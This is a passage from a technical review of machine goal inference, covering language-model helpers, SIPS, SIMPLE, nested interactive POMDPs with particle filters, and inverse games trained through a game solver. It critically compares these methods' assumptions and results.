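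These tests favour NOPA in one respect, because the main agent was a program and NOPA predicted its behaviour with the same planner that controlled it. A trial with people is therefore more informative. Ten participants completed 40 trials on ten of the test episodes, either alone or with one of three helpers, without knowing which helper they had. NOPA again did best, ahead of a helper that followed the network's top guess and one that pursued a random goal. Its speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the program (p = 0.40), but with only ten episodes, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Another limitation is that the participants were controlling a character in a simulator.

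### Later helpers and open-ended goals

More recent home assistants mostly use language models, which can suggest goals without thousands of training episodes in the same apartments. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model generates goals the person might have next from a description of the scene and a record of the goals already completed or rejected. These suggested goals are the particles, and each joystick movement multiplies a particle's weight by the movement's probability under that goal. As in NOPA, the update does not divide by the proposal probability.

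If the movements don't fit any of the suggested goals, the robot returns full control to the person. This simple check protects against cases where the person's goal is not among those suggested, which cannot be detected from the weights alone. In a study with 12 participants, the method reduced the time they spent steering. They still had to correct small errors in the robot's movements, so the benefit came from sharing control and not from goal inference alone.

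Other designs differ in how they handle uncertainty. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) keeps a ranked list of goals from a language model and asks the person a question when it is too unsure. *HINT-Plan* (2026) uses a vision-language model to infer the person's goal, then plans for the person and the robot together. It assumes that the person will cooperate and keep pursuing the inferred goal, so a wrong inference affects the whole joint plan.

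Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, moved the scoring into training. Their language model watches someone's behaviour and returns a short list of possible goals or beliefs with a probability q for each. During training, it earns the reward

reward = Σ q × ln P(goal, actions) − Σ q × ln q

where a planner or another language model estimates how well each goal explains the actions. Nobody has to label the true goals. For a given list, the reward is highest when the probabilities match the posterior over that list, and it then equals the logarithm of the list's total P(goal, actions). In the earlier example with four doors, listing only door A earns at most ln 0.10, or −2.30. Listing A and B earns up to −1.90, and listing all four up to −1.61, so the model gains by covering more of the plausible goals. This works only if the entries are different, since listing A twice at 0.5 each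 would also earn −1.61.

In use, MindZero proposes goals in a single pass, and no planner checks them. Zhang and colleagues tested it on household tasks that build on those of Puig and colleagues, and on a grid world where a helper must work out which two coloured blocks someone wants to put together. It was faster and more accurate than methods that do inverse planning at the time of use. In the household tasks, a language model rather than a planner provided the training score, so training also lacked an explicit model of planning. MindZero's proposed goals are still explicit, so a person can read them and compare them with what happened.

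### Completing a word from a few stacked letters

The 2024 version of SIPS shows that a proposer can be useful without being a neural network. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used an n-gram model, which predicts the next letter of a word from the few letters next to it, and fitted it to word frequencies. They point out that a neural network could learn the same statistics. The proposer first tries to complete the tower that the agent stacked last. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the proposer checks whether the agent moved a block to reach one underneath. If that fails too, it completes a random tower.

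The earlier example of "pink" shows how much one bad move can lower the probability of a guess. Once the agent has put "t" on top of "p", it can spell "pink" only by lifting "t" off and putting it down elsewhere, which takes two more moves than if it had put "t" on the table. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fitted β = 1, and at that value a move that adds two steps is exp(−2), or 0.14, times as probable as the best one. "Pink" therefore loses about 86% of its weight relative to a word for which the move added no steps. The proposer alone would keep suggesting "pink", because the letters "ink" are still there to complete.

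Each of the 100 participants watched eight of the experiment's 16 scenes. At every pause, they could type as many guesses as they liked and delete old ones. If a person had n guesses, the analysis gave each a probability of 1/n. It excluded the 175 responses, out of 800, in which people never changed their guesses or only added to them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the models with people using intersection over union, which is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap.

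| Compared with people's guesses | Overlap |
|---|---|
| SIPS with two particles | 0.35 |
| Exact inference over every word | 0.31 |
| The n-gram proposer alone | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Another group of people | 0.44 |

An overlap of 0.35 means two distributions share about 52% of their probability, and 0.31 means about 47%. The difference is small, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose the number of particles and other settings to give the closest match to these same participants. The overall figures are therefore modest evidence that people infer goals by sampling a few and checking them.

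Individual scenes give better evidence that people check their guesses against the agent's moves. In one, the agent put "m" on top of "f", which made "make" and "fake" unlikely and "take" the better guess. People inferred this, and SIPS and exact inference gave the same result, but the proposer alone did not. In general, when the letters suggested words that would have made the agent's moves irrational, people and SIPS were considerably more accurate than the proposer.

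The planner also made up for much of the weakness of a bad proposer. With 50 samples, a proposer that always completed a random tower gave the true word an average probability of 0.070. Weighting the samples by the planner raised this to 0.160, close to the 0.176 that the full proposer achieved with the same planner. With only two samples the gap was wider, 0.115 against 0.153, so a good proposer matters more when the observer can check only a few goals.

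### Two agents that push, chase and block

When two agents get in each other's way, the observer has to explain the movements of both at once. *PHASE* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2021) presents 500 short animations of two such agents, drawn as simple shapes that move around walls and push objects under simulated physics. Each agent either has one of 14 goals of its own, such as moving the pink object to a certain corner, or tries to help or hinder the other.

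The SIMPLE method infers both agents' goals, whether either is helping or hindering the other, and how strong each one is. Strength matters because a weak agent that fails to move an object looks much like an agent that doesn't want to move it. If at most one agent has a social goal, the values used to make the animations allow up to 15,680 combinations. SIMPLE simulates 15 proposals, then revises and simulates all 15 again in each of six rounds, for a total of 105 simulations.

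SIMPLE proposes goals from the observed movements, mostly without a trained network. A hand-written rule favours goals that an agent has reached or moved towards. Whether an agent is helping or hindering is chosen at random, and a small trained network estimates only the agents' strengths. In each round, SIMPLE finds a short stretch where the simulation differs from the animation and uses only that stretch to propose new goals. This helps when one agent blocks another, because the blocked agent's goal may be obvious only before the two make contact.

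| Method | Goals identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Better of two trained networks | 48.5% |
| SIMPLE, first proposals only | 79.5% |
| SIMPLE, revised using the whole animation | 83.5% |
| SIMPLE, revised using short stretches | 87.0% |
| Most common human answer | 97.0% |

Fifteen scored proposals gave SIMPLE most of its advantage, and the 90 further simulations added 7.5 percentage points. But the comparison with the networks favors SIMPLE, because they had only 320 animations to learn from, while SIMPLE used the same physics engine and planner that had produced the animations.

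SIMPLE's probabilities should also be treated with caution. The Metropolis–Hastings rule should divide by the probability of proposing the new hypothesis, but the formula in the paper multiplies by it. An algorithm that followed this formula would favour the hand-written rule's guesses twice, first when proposing them and again when accepting them. SIMPLE also weights the particles by their likelihood at the end, which would count the evidence twice if the earlier rounds had already sampled from the posterior. These problems need not change which goal has the highest probability, and the accuracy figures depend only on that.

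In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested SIMPLE again with 36 possible goals and 200 new participants. The probabilities SIMPLE assigned to goals correlated with the distribution of people's answers at r = 0.82. The correlation was below 0.6 for every alternative, including a trained graph network, Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a version of inverse planning without physics.

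SIMPLE did worst when two agents wanted the same object in different places. It identified 59% of goals in these scenes, while individual participants averaged 76%. In one scene, the green agent stole a blue circle to take it to a corner of its own, but SIMPLE assigned much of the probability to green wanting to keep the circle away from red's corner. The two goals lead to nearly the same movements for most of the animation, so a score that compares positions frame by frame barely distinguishes them.

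Ying and colleagues acknowledge that SIMPLE needs a lot of computation because it runs so many simulations, and they leave training a network to do its inference for future work. The model also simplifies the scenes by assuming that each agent knows the other's goal from the start, so the observer never has to infer what one agent believes the other wants.

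## Inferring what one agent thinks another agent wants

People who help or hinder someone often have to guess what that person wants. Suppose Alice wants to put the red and blue blocks side by side, but her first steps suggest that she wants the red and green ones. Bob wants to help, so he carries the green block towards her. SIMPLE assumes that agents know each other's goals, so it would treat Bob as knowingly bringing Alice the wrong block. To judge whether he meant to help, an observer has to infer what he believed Alice wanted when he picked it up.

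An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose red–green and red–blue are the only possible pairs, and Bob initially thinks they are equally likely. Alice's steps have probability 0.6 if she wants red–green and 0.2 if she wants red–blue, so Bob now gives red–green a probability of 0.75. The table shows how likely Bob would be to carry the green block to her.

| | If Bob thinks she wants red and green | If Bob thinks she wants red and blue | Averaged over Bob's belief |
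|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is helping | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.625 |
| Bob is hindering | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.1125 |

If the observer starts out undecided about whether Bob is helping, the last column gives a probability of 0.85 that he is. An observer who knows what Alice wants, and assumes that Bob knows it too, would use the middle column of numbers and get 0.25. Even if Alice later makes her goal obvious by reaching for the blue block, the observer should judge Bob's earlier move by what he could have known at the time.

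### Levels of belief

The standard way to describe such reasoning starts with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models a single agent that cannot see everything. The agent has a belief, which is a probability for each possible state of the world. After every action, it predicts how the state has changed and corrects the prediction using what it observes. It chooses its next action based on its belief. A POMDP represents other agents only as a kind of noise in the environment.

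*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends the POMDP by adding models of the other agents to the state. In this interactive POMDP, an agent has beliefs about the physical world and about the other agents' minds. A model can represent another agent as rational, with beliefs and preferences (an intentional model), or as a simple mechanism that follows fixed rules (a subintentional model).

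Bob's beliefs may concern Alice's beliefs, which may concern Bob's, and so on without end. Practical versions therefore stop at a fixed level. An interactive state is everything that an agent at a given level is uncertain about:

- At level 0, it is the physical state alone.
- At level 1, it is the physical state, the other agent's level-0 belief and the other agent's goal.
- At level 2, it is the physical state, the other agent's level-1 belief and the other agent's goal.

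An agent above level 0 reasons about the mind of an agent one level below. If Alice is at level 0, she plans as though Bob had no mind. Bob, at level 1, has beliefs about her goal. The observer, at level 2, has beliefs about Bob's goal and about what Bob believes. Game theorists often assume an equilibrium instead, in which every agent's strategy is a best response to the others' and there is no lowest level.

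Updating a nested belief takes more computation than updating an ordinary one. To predict what happens next, Bob has to predict Alice's action, which depends on her goal and her belief. He then has to work out what she will see and how her belief will change. Planning can require the same reasoning. For example, honking is useful only because it changes what another driver believes, so a planner can't work out its value without simulating that driver's inference.

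### How the particles multiply

*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) adapts particle filtering to nested beliefs. In its interactive particle filter, each particle contains a possible physical state and a possible mind for the other agent. That mind has its own belief, which the algorithm represents with another set of particles. With ten particles in each set, a level-0 belief takes 10 particles. A level-1 belief takes 110, because each of its ten particles contains a belief with ten more. A level-2 belief takes 1,110 and a level-3 belief takes 11,110.

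Their filter needed less computation than a method that divides the space of beliefs into a regular grid, but the exponential growth remains. The filter also doesn't reduce the computation needed for planning. If an agent has five actions and could observe either of two things after each one, it could end up in any of 100,000 situations after five steps, each with its own belief. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz reduced this number by sampling only the likely observations, which helped substantially but did not remove the problem.

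Using very few particles at the lower levels, where most of them are, saves computation but introduces an error that extra particles at the top cannot remove. Suppose a network proposes red–green and red–blue equally often as Alice's goal, and the observer gives each simulated Bob only one proposal. A single proposal always gets all the probability, so each simulated Bob is certain of that pair. On average, Bob's belief in red–green is then 0.5 instead of 0.75. The observer estimates the probability that Bob is helping as 0.72, even after averaging over a million simulated Bobs. Giving each Bob two proposals raises the estimate to 0.79, but the correct value is 0.85.

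A formula from Rainforth (2018), in *Nesting Probabilistic Programs*, describes this effect in general. The expected squared error of a nested estimate is approximately

σ² ÷ N₀ + δ² ÷ N₁²

where N₀ is the number of outer samples, N₁ is the number of inner samples for each outer one, and σ and δ are constants that depend on the problem. Increasing N₀ shrinks only the first term. Halving the typical error takes four times as many outer samples and twice as many inner samples for each, which is eight times the work. Ordinary sampling needs only four times the work for the same improvement.

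*Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) used nested sampling to model a chase on a map of Bremen, Germany. Its probabilistic program, which makes random choices and can be conditioned on a result, simulates one agent within its simulation of another. A chaser with a 45-degree field of view searches for a runner who has ten possible starting points and ten possible destinations. The runner knows where the chaser is now, perhaps from police radio, but not where the chaser will go next.

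At each step, the program works as follows:

1. It picks a random destination for the chaser and plans a route there.
2. For this route, it imagines L runners, each with a random start, destination and route.
3. Each imagined runner imagines one route for a naive chaser who is not reasoning about anyone. The longer the runner would be visible, the lower the weight of the runner's route.
4. The chaser's route gets a higher weight the longer it would keep the imagined runners in view.

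The program does this for K chaser routes, resamples them by weight, and keeps only the next step of each before starting again. Each step therefore uses K × L runner routes, or 5,000 if K is 100 and L is 50, and the same number of naive chaser routes within them. The method passes weighted samples from each level to the one above without estimating a complete belief at the lower level. As Seaman and colleagues explain, it therefore differs from the nested estimates that Rainforth analysed, and it works even with one runner route per chaser route.

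But the program has no trained network for guessing where the runner might be. It picks starts and destinations uniformly from 100 combinations, most of which may be poor guesses, and it learns nothing from one chase to speed up the next.

### One network for each level

Jha and colleagues (AAAI 2024) add trained networks to the interactive POMDP, a model of nested reasoning. An earlier network by Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2019) learned to imitate the whole nested update in its hidden state. According to Jha and colleagues, that network could choose actions for agents with given goals but could not infer goals from observed actions. Their method keeps the nested model and uses networks only to propose what goes into it.

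They train the networks from the bottom level up. A level-1 driver infers other drivers' goals at every moment, so simulating thousands of training episodes with such drivers would be slow if every inference had to be exact. The networks for the lower level do this inference instead. In their driving experiment, the sequence is:

| Simulated drivers | How the drivers infer | What the new network proposes |
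|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Exactly | The physical state, including cars the driver can't see |
| Level 0 | With the state network | The goal of a level-0 driver |
| Level 1 | With both networks above | The goal of a level-1 driver |

All levels share the state network, so each extra level needs only one more goal network. The training loss is the same divergence as in inference compilation. Mistakes can accumulate in this sequence. If the first goal network is inaccurate, the simulated level-1 drivers act on inaccurate beliefs, and the next network learns to recognize drivers who differ slightly from those in the model.

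To propose an interactive state, the method needs a physical state, a goal and a belief for the other agent. It proposes them one time step after another, using the proposal from the previous step and everything observed so far. Within a time step, it draws the three parts separately:

Q(interactive state) = Q(belief) × Q(physical state) × Q(goal)

The other agent's belief is itself a probability distribution, and a network that proposes distributions over distributions would be hard to build. Jha and colleagues avoid needing one because, in their model, Bayes' rule determines the agent's new belief from its previous belief, last action and latest observation. The method runs this update, using particles because the exact version is too slow, and takes the result as the proposal. This makes the proposal for the belief identical to the model's own distribution, so their ratio is 1 and the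 belief drops out of the importance weight.

What remains is

w = Σ P(states | actions) × π(other's actions | other's beliefs, other's goal) ÷ (Q(states) × Q(goal))

where π is the planner's probability for the other agent's actions, and the sum runs over the actions that the agent might have taken. When the observer can see every position and every move, the states and actions are known and the weight simplifies to

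w = π(other's actions | other's beliefs, other's goal) ÷ Q(goal)

This is the weight from the four-doors example, except that the planner now also needs the other agent's beliefs at each step. It contains no prior over goals, which makes no difference if all goals are equally likely, because a constant factor cancels when the weights are divided by their total. The planner scores Bob's early moves against his early beliefs, so carrying the green block to Alice can still count as help even after it turns out to be useless.

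The weight corrects for bad guesses about the state and the goal but not for errors in the simulated belief. That belief comes from a limited number of particles, but the ratio of 1 treats it as exact. Rainforth's second term describes this kind of inner error. Using more or better particles at the lower level would reduce it.

Rerunning the sampler at every step helps with this too, because it replaces early particles that may give Bob a belief about a pair of blocks Alice has since walked past. But each rerun starts again from the beginning of the episode, so for an episode of 50 steps, the sampler processes 1,275 steps per particle instead of 50.

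Particles still multiply across nested levels, but the networks reduce how many are needed at each level. Each particle at the top contains a belief with its own set of particles, which may in turn contain others, so N particles at each of three levels produce on the order of N³ in total. If six good proposals can replace 45 possible goals, three levels need 216 combinations instead of 91,125.

### Alice, Bob and ten blocks

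The first experiment, Construction, is a larger version of the story about Alice and Bob, set on a 20 by 20 grid with ten coloured blocks. Alice plans as a level-0 agent and wants to put two particular blocks next to each other, which gives her 45 possible goals. Bob is a level-1 agent who wants to help or hinder her. Both can see the whole grid and each other's moves, but neither knows the other's goal. After every step, the observer must say whether Bob is helping or hindering. Since Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has two, there are 90 joint hypotheses.

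Jha and colleagues generated 100 test episodes and compared four methods. Exact inference scores all 90 hypotheses. The hybrid method uses a neural network's proposals for Alice's goal, and a variant replaces those proposals with uniform guesses. The fourth method is ToMnet, a neural network from Rabinowitz and colleagues, trained here to predict Bob's goal directly.

Six particles were enough to make the hybrid nearly as accurate as exact inference, while uniform proposals were much less accurate. ToMnet also performed poorly, and its accuracy rose more slowly during an episode and levelled off lower. The paper shows these accuracies in graphs and gives no exact figures in the text. Using more than six particles did not make the hybrid more accurate, but it did bring its probabilities closer to those of exact inference. This closer match matters to a helper that has to decide whether to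 act now or wait for more evidence.

How much the hybrid reduces the number of hypotheses it scores depends on whether a particle is a pair of goals or a single goal for Alice. Jha and colleagues describe six particles as 6.7% of the hypothesis space, which is 6 ÷ 90 and therefore counts pairs. On that reading, six particles cover only three of Alice's goals, because the hybrid always tries both of Bob's goals with each of hers, and the reduction is 15-fold. But the hybrid samples only Alice's goals, so a particle may instead be one goal for Alice. Six particles would then make twelve pairs, or 13% of the space, and the reduction would be 7.5-fold. The main text of the paper is compatible with both readings.

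The network proposed Alice's goal correctly about 17% of the time, but her goal is often ambiguous. After she picks up her first block, any of the nine pairs that include it could be her goal. If her path so far fits all nine equally well, even a perfect observer would name the right pair only 11% of the time. The network had also learned from episodes in which Alice was alone, but in the tests Bob was moving her blocks around.

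The observer also has several chances to include the right goal. If each proposal is right with probability 0.17, six proposals include Alice's true goal about 67% of the time, against 13% for six uniform guesses. With three proposals, the figures are 43% and 7%. In practice, the network's accuracy varies over an episode and probably rises towards the end, when it has more of Alice's moves as input. Even if Alice's true goal is missing from the proposals, the observer may still be right about Bob, who has only two possible goals.

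The observer usually seems to need the right pair, or at least several plausible ones, to reproduce what Bob believed. A partly correct guess can still be informative. If Alice wants red and blue and the observer considers only red and green, it would still recognize that taking the red block away hinders her. But six uniform guesses include at least one pair that shares a block with the true pair about 94% of the time, and uniform proposals still did badly.

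In one episode, Alice wanted the yellow and teal blocks and Bob was trying to stop her. When he moved to intercept her, the hybrid assigned a high probability to hindering. That probability fell when he picked up a block, because he could have been about to deliver it or take it away. It stayed lower while he walked towards the second block she needed, and became high again only when he kept her from reaching that block. The lower probability was the right response to the evidence, and a method that kept only one explanation for Bob's behaviour could not have produced it.

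### Drivers who can't see every car

In Construction, Bob sees everything the observer sees, so only goals are hidden. In the second experiment, Driving, parts of the world are hidden from the drivers too. Cars approach a simulated intersection, and each driver wants to go straight, turn left or turn right. Drivers can't see cars outside their field of view or behind buildings and other cars. At each step, a driver accelerates, brakes, steers left, steers right or honks to warn someone.

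To predict a car's next action, the observer may have to infer what one driver believes another driver knows. In one test episode, the green car's driver wanted to turn left. The hybrid inferred that this driver expected the red car to go straight and thought the red car's driver hadn't noticed the green car. It therefore predicted that the green car would honk, which it did. An observer that inferred only where each driver wanted to go would have had no reason to predict the honk.

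With nine particles, the hybrid predicted actions about as accurately as exact inference did with 72. ToMnet, trained here to predict actions, became much less accurate towards the end of an episode, when the cars were close together and each driver's choice depended most on the others. It never predicted a honk correctly. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the lack of robust nested reasoning. That is plausible, but a network can also miss an action because it is rare in the training data. A test with more examples of honking would help separate the two explanations.

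They also tested the methods on situations that the networks had not seen in training, with 100 episodes of each kind. The training episodes all had three cars and attentive drivers. One test added a fourth car, and the hybrid still did significantly better than ToMnet and uniform proposals. Its format for beliefs probably helped, because it has room for two cars in each of eight lanes and can fit a fourth car without any change to the networks.

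In the other test, one of the three drivers ignored the other cars. The hybrid again did better than the alternatives. Increasing its particles to a quarter of the full number brought its probabilities closer to those of exact inference but slightly lowered its accuracy. Jha and colleagues explain that the additional hypotheses made it less confident in its predictions. If the model expects drivers to pay attention, adding particles also brings the observer closer to an answer that may not fit an inattentive driver.

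### Agents who don't match the model

In both experiments, the planners that score the hypotheses also produced the behaviour in the test episodes. Bob inferred Alice's goal by Bayes' rule and chose his moves with the same planner that the observer used to interpret them. Under these conditions, no observer can do better on average than exact inference, and the experiments show that inference with only a few proposals comes close. They do not show how well either method would do if Bob planned differently. The comparison with ToMnet is also uneven, because ToMnet had to learn from examples what was already built into the hybrid's planner. The inattentive driver is the only test in which an agent clearly departs from the behaviour in the training episodes.

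No people took part, either as agents or as judges of what the agents wanted. People are probably harder to predict than simulated agents. Many researchers train artificial agents by having them play with copies of themselves, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that such agents perform poorly with people, especially in cooperative tasks. Jha and colleagues train their networks differently, but still only on simulated agents that reason as the model prescribes. A person in Bob's place might forget what Alice did earlier, settle on one guess about her goal, or help in a way that suits himself.

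The experiments also stop at level 2. Jha and colleagues argue that this is enough for most everyday social reasoning, but they leave open how an observer could find out which level a situation requires. In their opening illustration, Alice works out whether Bob means to help or hinder her so that she can choose her route, but she never does this in the Construction experiment that follows. A more sophisticated Alice might walk towards the wrong block first so that a hostile Bob would guard it. She would then be a level-2 agent, because she would be reasoning about a level-1 Bob, and an observer would need to reason at level 3.

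At that level, an observer would have to consider 45 possible goals for Alice, two goals that Alice might attribute to Bob, and 45 goals that Alice might think Bob attributes to her, for a total of 4,050 combinations. If six proposals were still enough wherever there are 45 goals, the hybrid would need only 72 combinations. The possible saving grows with depth, from 7.5-fold for the observer of Bob to about 56-fold here. But errors in the simulated beliefs could also grow, since each level relies on estimates from the one below, and these experiments do not test how quickly that happens.

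More recent work has moved to busier settings by giving up some of this explicit structure. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that have to cooperate in simulated battles without communicating. Each agent first learns to infer its own goals and beliefs from its actions. Because it already knows them, it can check its answers without labelled data. It also checks whether the inferred goal and belief would lead it to repeat the same actions. It then applies the same networks to other agents' actions, assuming that their behaviour reflects their goals in much the same way.

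With limited training, MetaMind won 54% more often than earlier agents that also worked without central control. Win rate measures how well the agents fought, not whether they inferred the right goals. MetaMind represents each goal as a learned list of numbers, and its networks produce a single estimate of that goal at each step. A planner has no alternative goals to weigh, so a MetaMind agent may misread an agent whose habits differ from its own without any sign that another explanation would fit better.

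## Training a network through a game solver

MetaMind represents goals as lists of numbers that only its own networks can use. But a network can learn to output readable goals if its output has to pass through an explicit model of behaviour during training. *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Liu, Peters and colleagues, 2024) trains a network this way for a robot car that has to infer where another driver is going. The explicit model is a game solver, a program that calculates how several agents with given objectives would move if each took the others into account. After training, the network infers goals without the solver.

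### Games and inverse games

A game is any situation in which an agent's best choice depends on what others choose. Suppose two friends are walking together, and one prefers 3 km/h and the other 6, but neither wants to leave the other behind. Each walker's cost is the squared difference from their preferred speed plus the squared difference from the other's speed. The slower walker's best speed is then halfway between 3 km/h and the friend's speed, and the faster walker's is halfway between 6 km/h and the friend's speed. Both conditions hold only when the slower walker goes at 4 km/h and the faster at 5. These speeds form a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no agent can do better by changing only their own.

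In a generalized Nash equilibrium, one agent's plan can also limit which plans are open to the others. For example, two cars can't use the same piece of road at once. A car's plan is a whole trajectory, and finding the best possible one for every car is usually too hard. Solvers therefore look for a local equilibrium, where no agent gains from a small change to its own plan.

In an inverse game, an observer infers the players' objectives from their behaviour. From the friends' speeds of 4 and 5 km/h, the observer infers that they prefer 3 and 6 km/h. An observer who ignored the interaction would conclude that they prefer 4 and 5 km/h.

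### Equilibrium or levels

Finite levels of reasoning give a different prediction. A level-0 fast walker ignores the friend and walks at 6 km/h. A level-1 slow walker expects this and chooses 4.5 km/h. A level-2 fast walker expects 4.5 and chooses 5.25, and a level-3 slow walker expects 5.25 and chooses 4.125. In this example the speeds approach the equilibrium as the levels rise, but in some games the players' choices never converge.

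An equilibrium is easier to compute because the solver finds every agent's plan at once. It doesn't have to model beliefs about beliefs, so it doesn't need the nested sets of particles from the previous section. But this approach assumes that the agents know one another's objectives and only the observer is uncertain. SIMPLE made the same assumption about its animated shapes. Under this assumption, drivers have no reason to honk, because each one already knows where the others are and what they want.

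A walker's mistaken beliefs can therefore mislead the observer. Suppose the slower walker wrongly thinks the friend also prefers 3 km/h, and so walks at 3 km/h. The faster walker knows both preferences and walks at 5 km/h. An observer who assumes both are well informed would infer preferences of 1 and 7 km/h.

*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) describes two cars, one of which wants to change lanes. Both drivers are wrong about which lane the other wants, so they block each other. An observer who assumes the drivers know each other's objectives might conclude that both want to stay where they are. Khan and colleagues instead model each driver as solving a private version of the game, with a guess about the other's objective, and they infer the guesses along with the objectives.

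In their simulation, this eventually showed that one driver was wrong about the other's lane. The early estimates were wrong, and the other driver's guess could not be determined once the cars had separated. They call this level-2 inference, but each driver holds a single guess, whereas Bob in the Construction experiment assigned a probability to each of Alice's goals.

A game can also have several equilibria. For instance, when two cars meet at a narrow gap, either could go first. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020) describes a robot that keeps a belief over which equilibrium the agents are playing and updates it much as a particle filter would. This requires solving several games at every planning step.

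Some inverse games can be solved without particles or a network. In *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026), Bayes' rule has an exact formula because the observations depend linearly on the unknown parameters and the errors follow a normal distribution. The posterior is therefore also a normal distribution, which has only one peak. That suits a preference such as how much a driver dislikes braking, but it can't represent uncertainty about whether a driver will turn left or go straight.

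### Through the autoencoder and back

That choice between left and straight is the main test for Liu and colleagues. A robot car and a human driver approach an intersection from opposite sides. The human's goal is a point on the road, given by two coordinates, and the robot doesn't know it. During training, each observation goes through these steps:

1. The encoder, a neural network, takes the positions and orientations of both cars over 15 time steps. It returns a normal distribution over a latent variable z, a list of 16 numbers with no meaning of their own.
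2. The algorithm samples a value of z from this distribution.
3. The decoder, another network, turns z into the two coordinates of a goal.
4. The game solver calculates equilibrium trajectories for both cars, given that goal.
5. The algorithm compares these trajectories with the observed ones and adjusts both networks to bring them closer.

A variational autoencoder is a network that learns to compress data into a latent variable and reconstruct it. This one is unusual because it reconstructs the data by producing a goal and then solving a game with that goal. After training, only the first three steps are used. The encoder runs once, and the robot can then sample and decode as many values of z as it needs.

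The latent variable z lets the network represent several possible goals. The encoder's distribution over z has only one peak, but the decoder can map some values of z to a goal on the left and others to a goal straight ahead. The sampled goals then form two clusters.

If y stands for the observations, the training loss is the average of

ln q(z | y) − ln p(y | z) − ln p(z)

over sampled values of z. Here q(z | y) is the encoder's distribution, and p(z) is a standard normal distribution. The middle term measures how far the solver's trajectories are from the observed ones. The other two penalize the encoder for moving away from p(z), so it should do so only as far as the observations justify. When they reveal little, the samples should resemble the learned prior, which is what the decoder produces from values of z drawn from p(z).

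### The gradient through the solver

Training the networks requires computing how the trajectories would change if the goal moved slightly. The solver searches for an equilibrium in many small steps, and tracking the goal's effect through each one would be slow. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) had already shown how to avoid this.

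At a local equilibrium, a set of equations F(v, θ) = 0 holds, where θ is the goal and v contains the agents' plans and some auxiliary numbers for the constraints. If θ changes a little, v has to change by just enough to keep F at zero. This gives

dv/dθ = −(∂F/∂v)⁻¹ × ∂F/∂θ

which requires solving one system of linear equations at the equilibrium. The derivative doesn't exist everywhere, for example at some points where a constraint is just starting to matter, but the 2022 paper includes workarounds and reports that such cases are rare.

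For the two walkers, the equations are 2a − b − 3 = 0 and 2b − a − θ = 0, where a and b are their speeds and θ is the faster walker's unknown preference. The formula gives derivatives with respect to θ of 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b, so raising θ by 0.3 km/h raises the slower walker's speed by 0.1 km/h and the faster one's by 0.2 km/h. If the network estimates θ = 4.5, the solver predicts speeds of 3.5 and 4, but the observed speeds were 4 and 5. Both predictions are too low, so the gradient moves the estimate up towards 6.

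Training the network doesn't require a label with the right answer, 6. The network's output means "preferred speed" because the solver uses it as one, and only 6 reproduces what the walkers did. At the intersection, the decoder's two numbers similarly have to be the coordinates of a goal, because the solver steers the human's car towards them.

Inference compilation, by contrast, trains a network on simulated episodes with known goals, so it needs a prior to sample those goals from. Training through the solver needs only recordings of behaviour, from which it learns the prior.

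Liu and colleagues tested this on a simulated highway, where one car follows another in a single lane and the network infers the rear driver's preferred speed. The true preferences clustered around 6 and 14 m/s, and the network learned a prior that closely matched them from 20,000 unlabeled observations. When a slower car blocked the rear driver, many preferred speeds fitted the data, so the inferred distribution was appropriately broad.

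However, the meaning of the output depends on the assumed costs. If the friends care twice as much about staying together as the observer assumes, they will walk at 4.2 and 4.8 km/h, and the observer will infer preferences of 3.6 and 5.4 km/h instead of 3 and 6. These incorrect preferences are as easy to interpret as the true ones and reproduce the walkers' speeds exactly.

### Fewer collisions at a simulated intersection

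Liu and colleagues simulated 560 episodes at the intersection and cut them into 34,600 overlapping observations. Training the network on these took 14 hours. The robot then drew 1,000 samples of the human's goal at each time step, in about 7 milliseconds. In a separate demonstration with four cars, the network updated its estimates of three human goals about 150 times a second.

They compared this with maximum likelihood, which ignores the prior and returns only the goal that makes the observed movements most probable. Before the human reaches the intersection, many goals explain the movements about equally well, so the choice can be almost arbitrary. In one episode, the maximum-likelihood robot assumed that the human would go straight, drove on and collided when the human turned left.

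The main comparison used 1,500 trials. The table gives collision rates for those where the human turned left.

| How the robot plans | Human reaches the intersection first | Robot reaches it first |
|---|---|---|
| Network, using the whole distribution | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Network, using the most probable goal | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood, random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood, starting guess from the learned prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
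| One fixed guess from the learned prior | 17.83% | 7.59% |

The first column is the hardest setting because the robot has to recognize the turn in time to give way. Maximum likelihood did barely better there than a guess that the robot never updated. Most of the improvement came from combining the learned prior with the observations, since even using only the network's most probable goal led to very few collisions. Using the whole distribution reduced the collision rate further in both settings, although in the hardest one the difference may be a single trial. The percentages in that column fit a total of 129 trials, so one trial is 0.78%.

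Liu and colleagues counted a collision whenever the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the human's goal, so not every collision involved contact. The simulated human planned with the same kind of game solver and the same costs used to train the network, and drew goals from the same distribution. The results therefore show the value of a good prior and a measure of uncertainty when the model is right. They don't show how much the solver contributes to accuracy, because Liu and colleagues didn't test a similar network trained without one. They also didn't compare the samples with exact inference, which Jha and colleagues did for nested reasoning.

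### Adding a camera image

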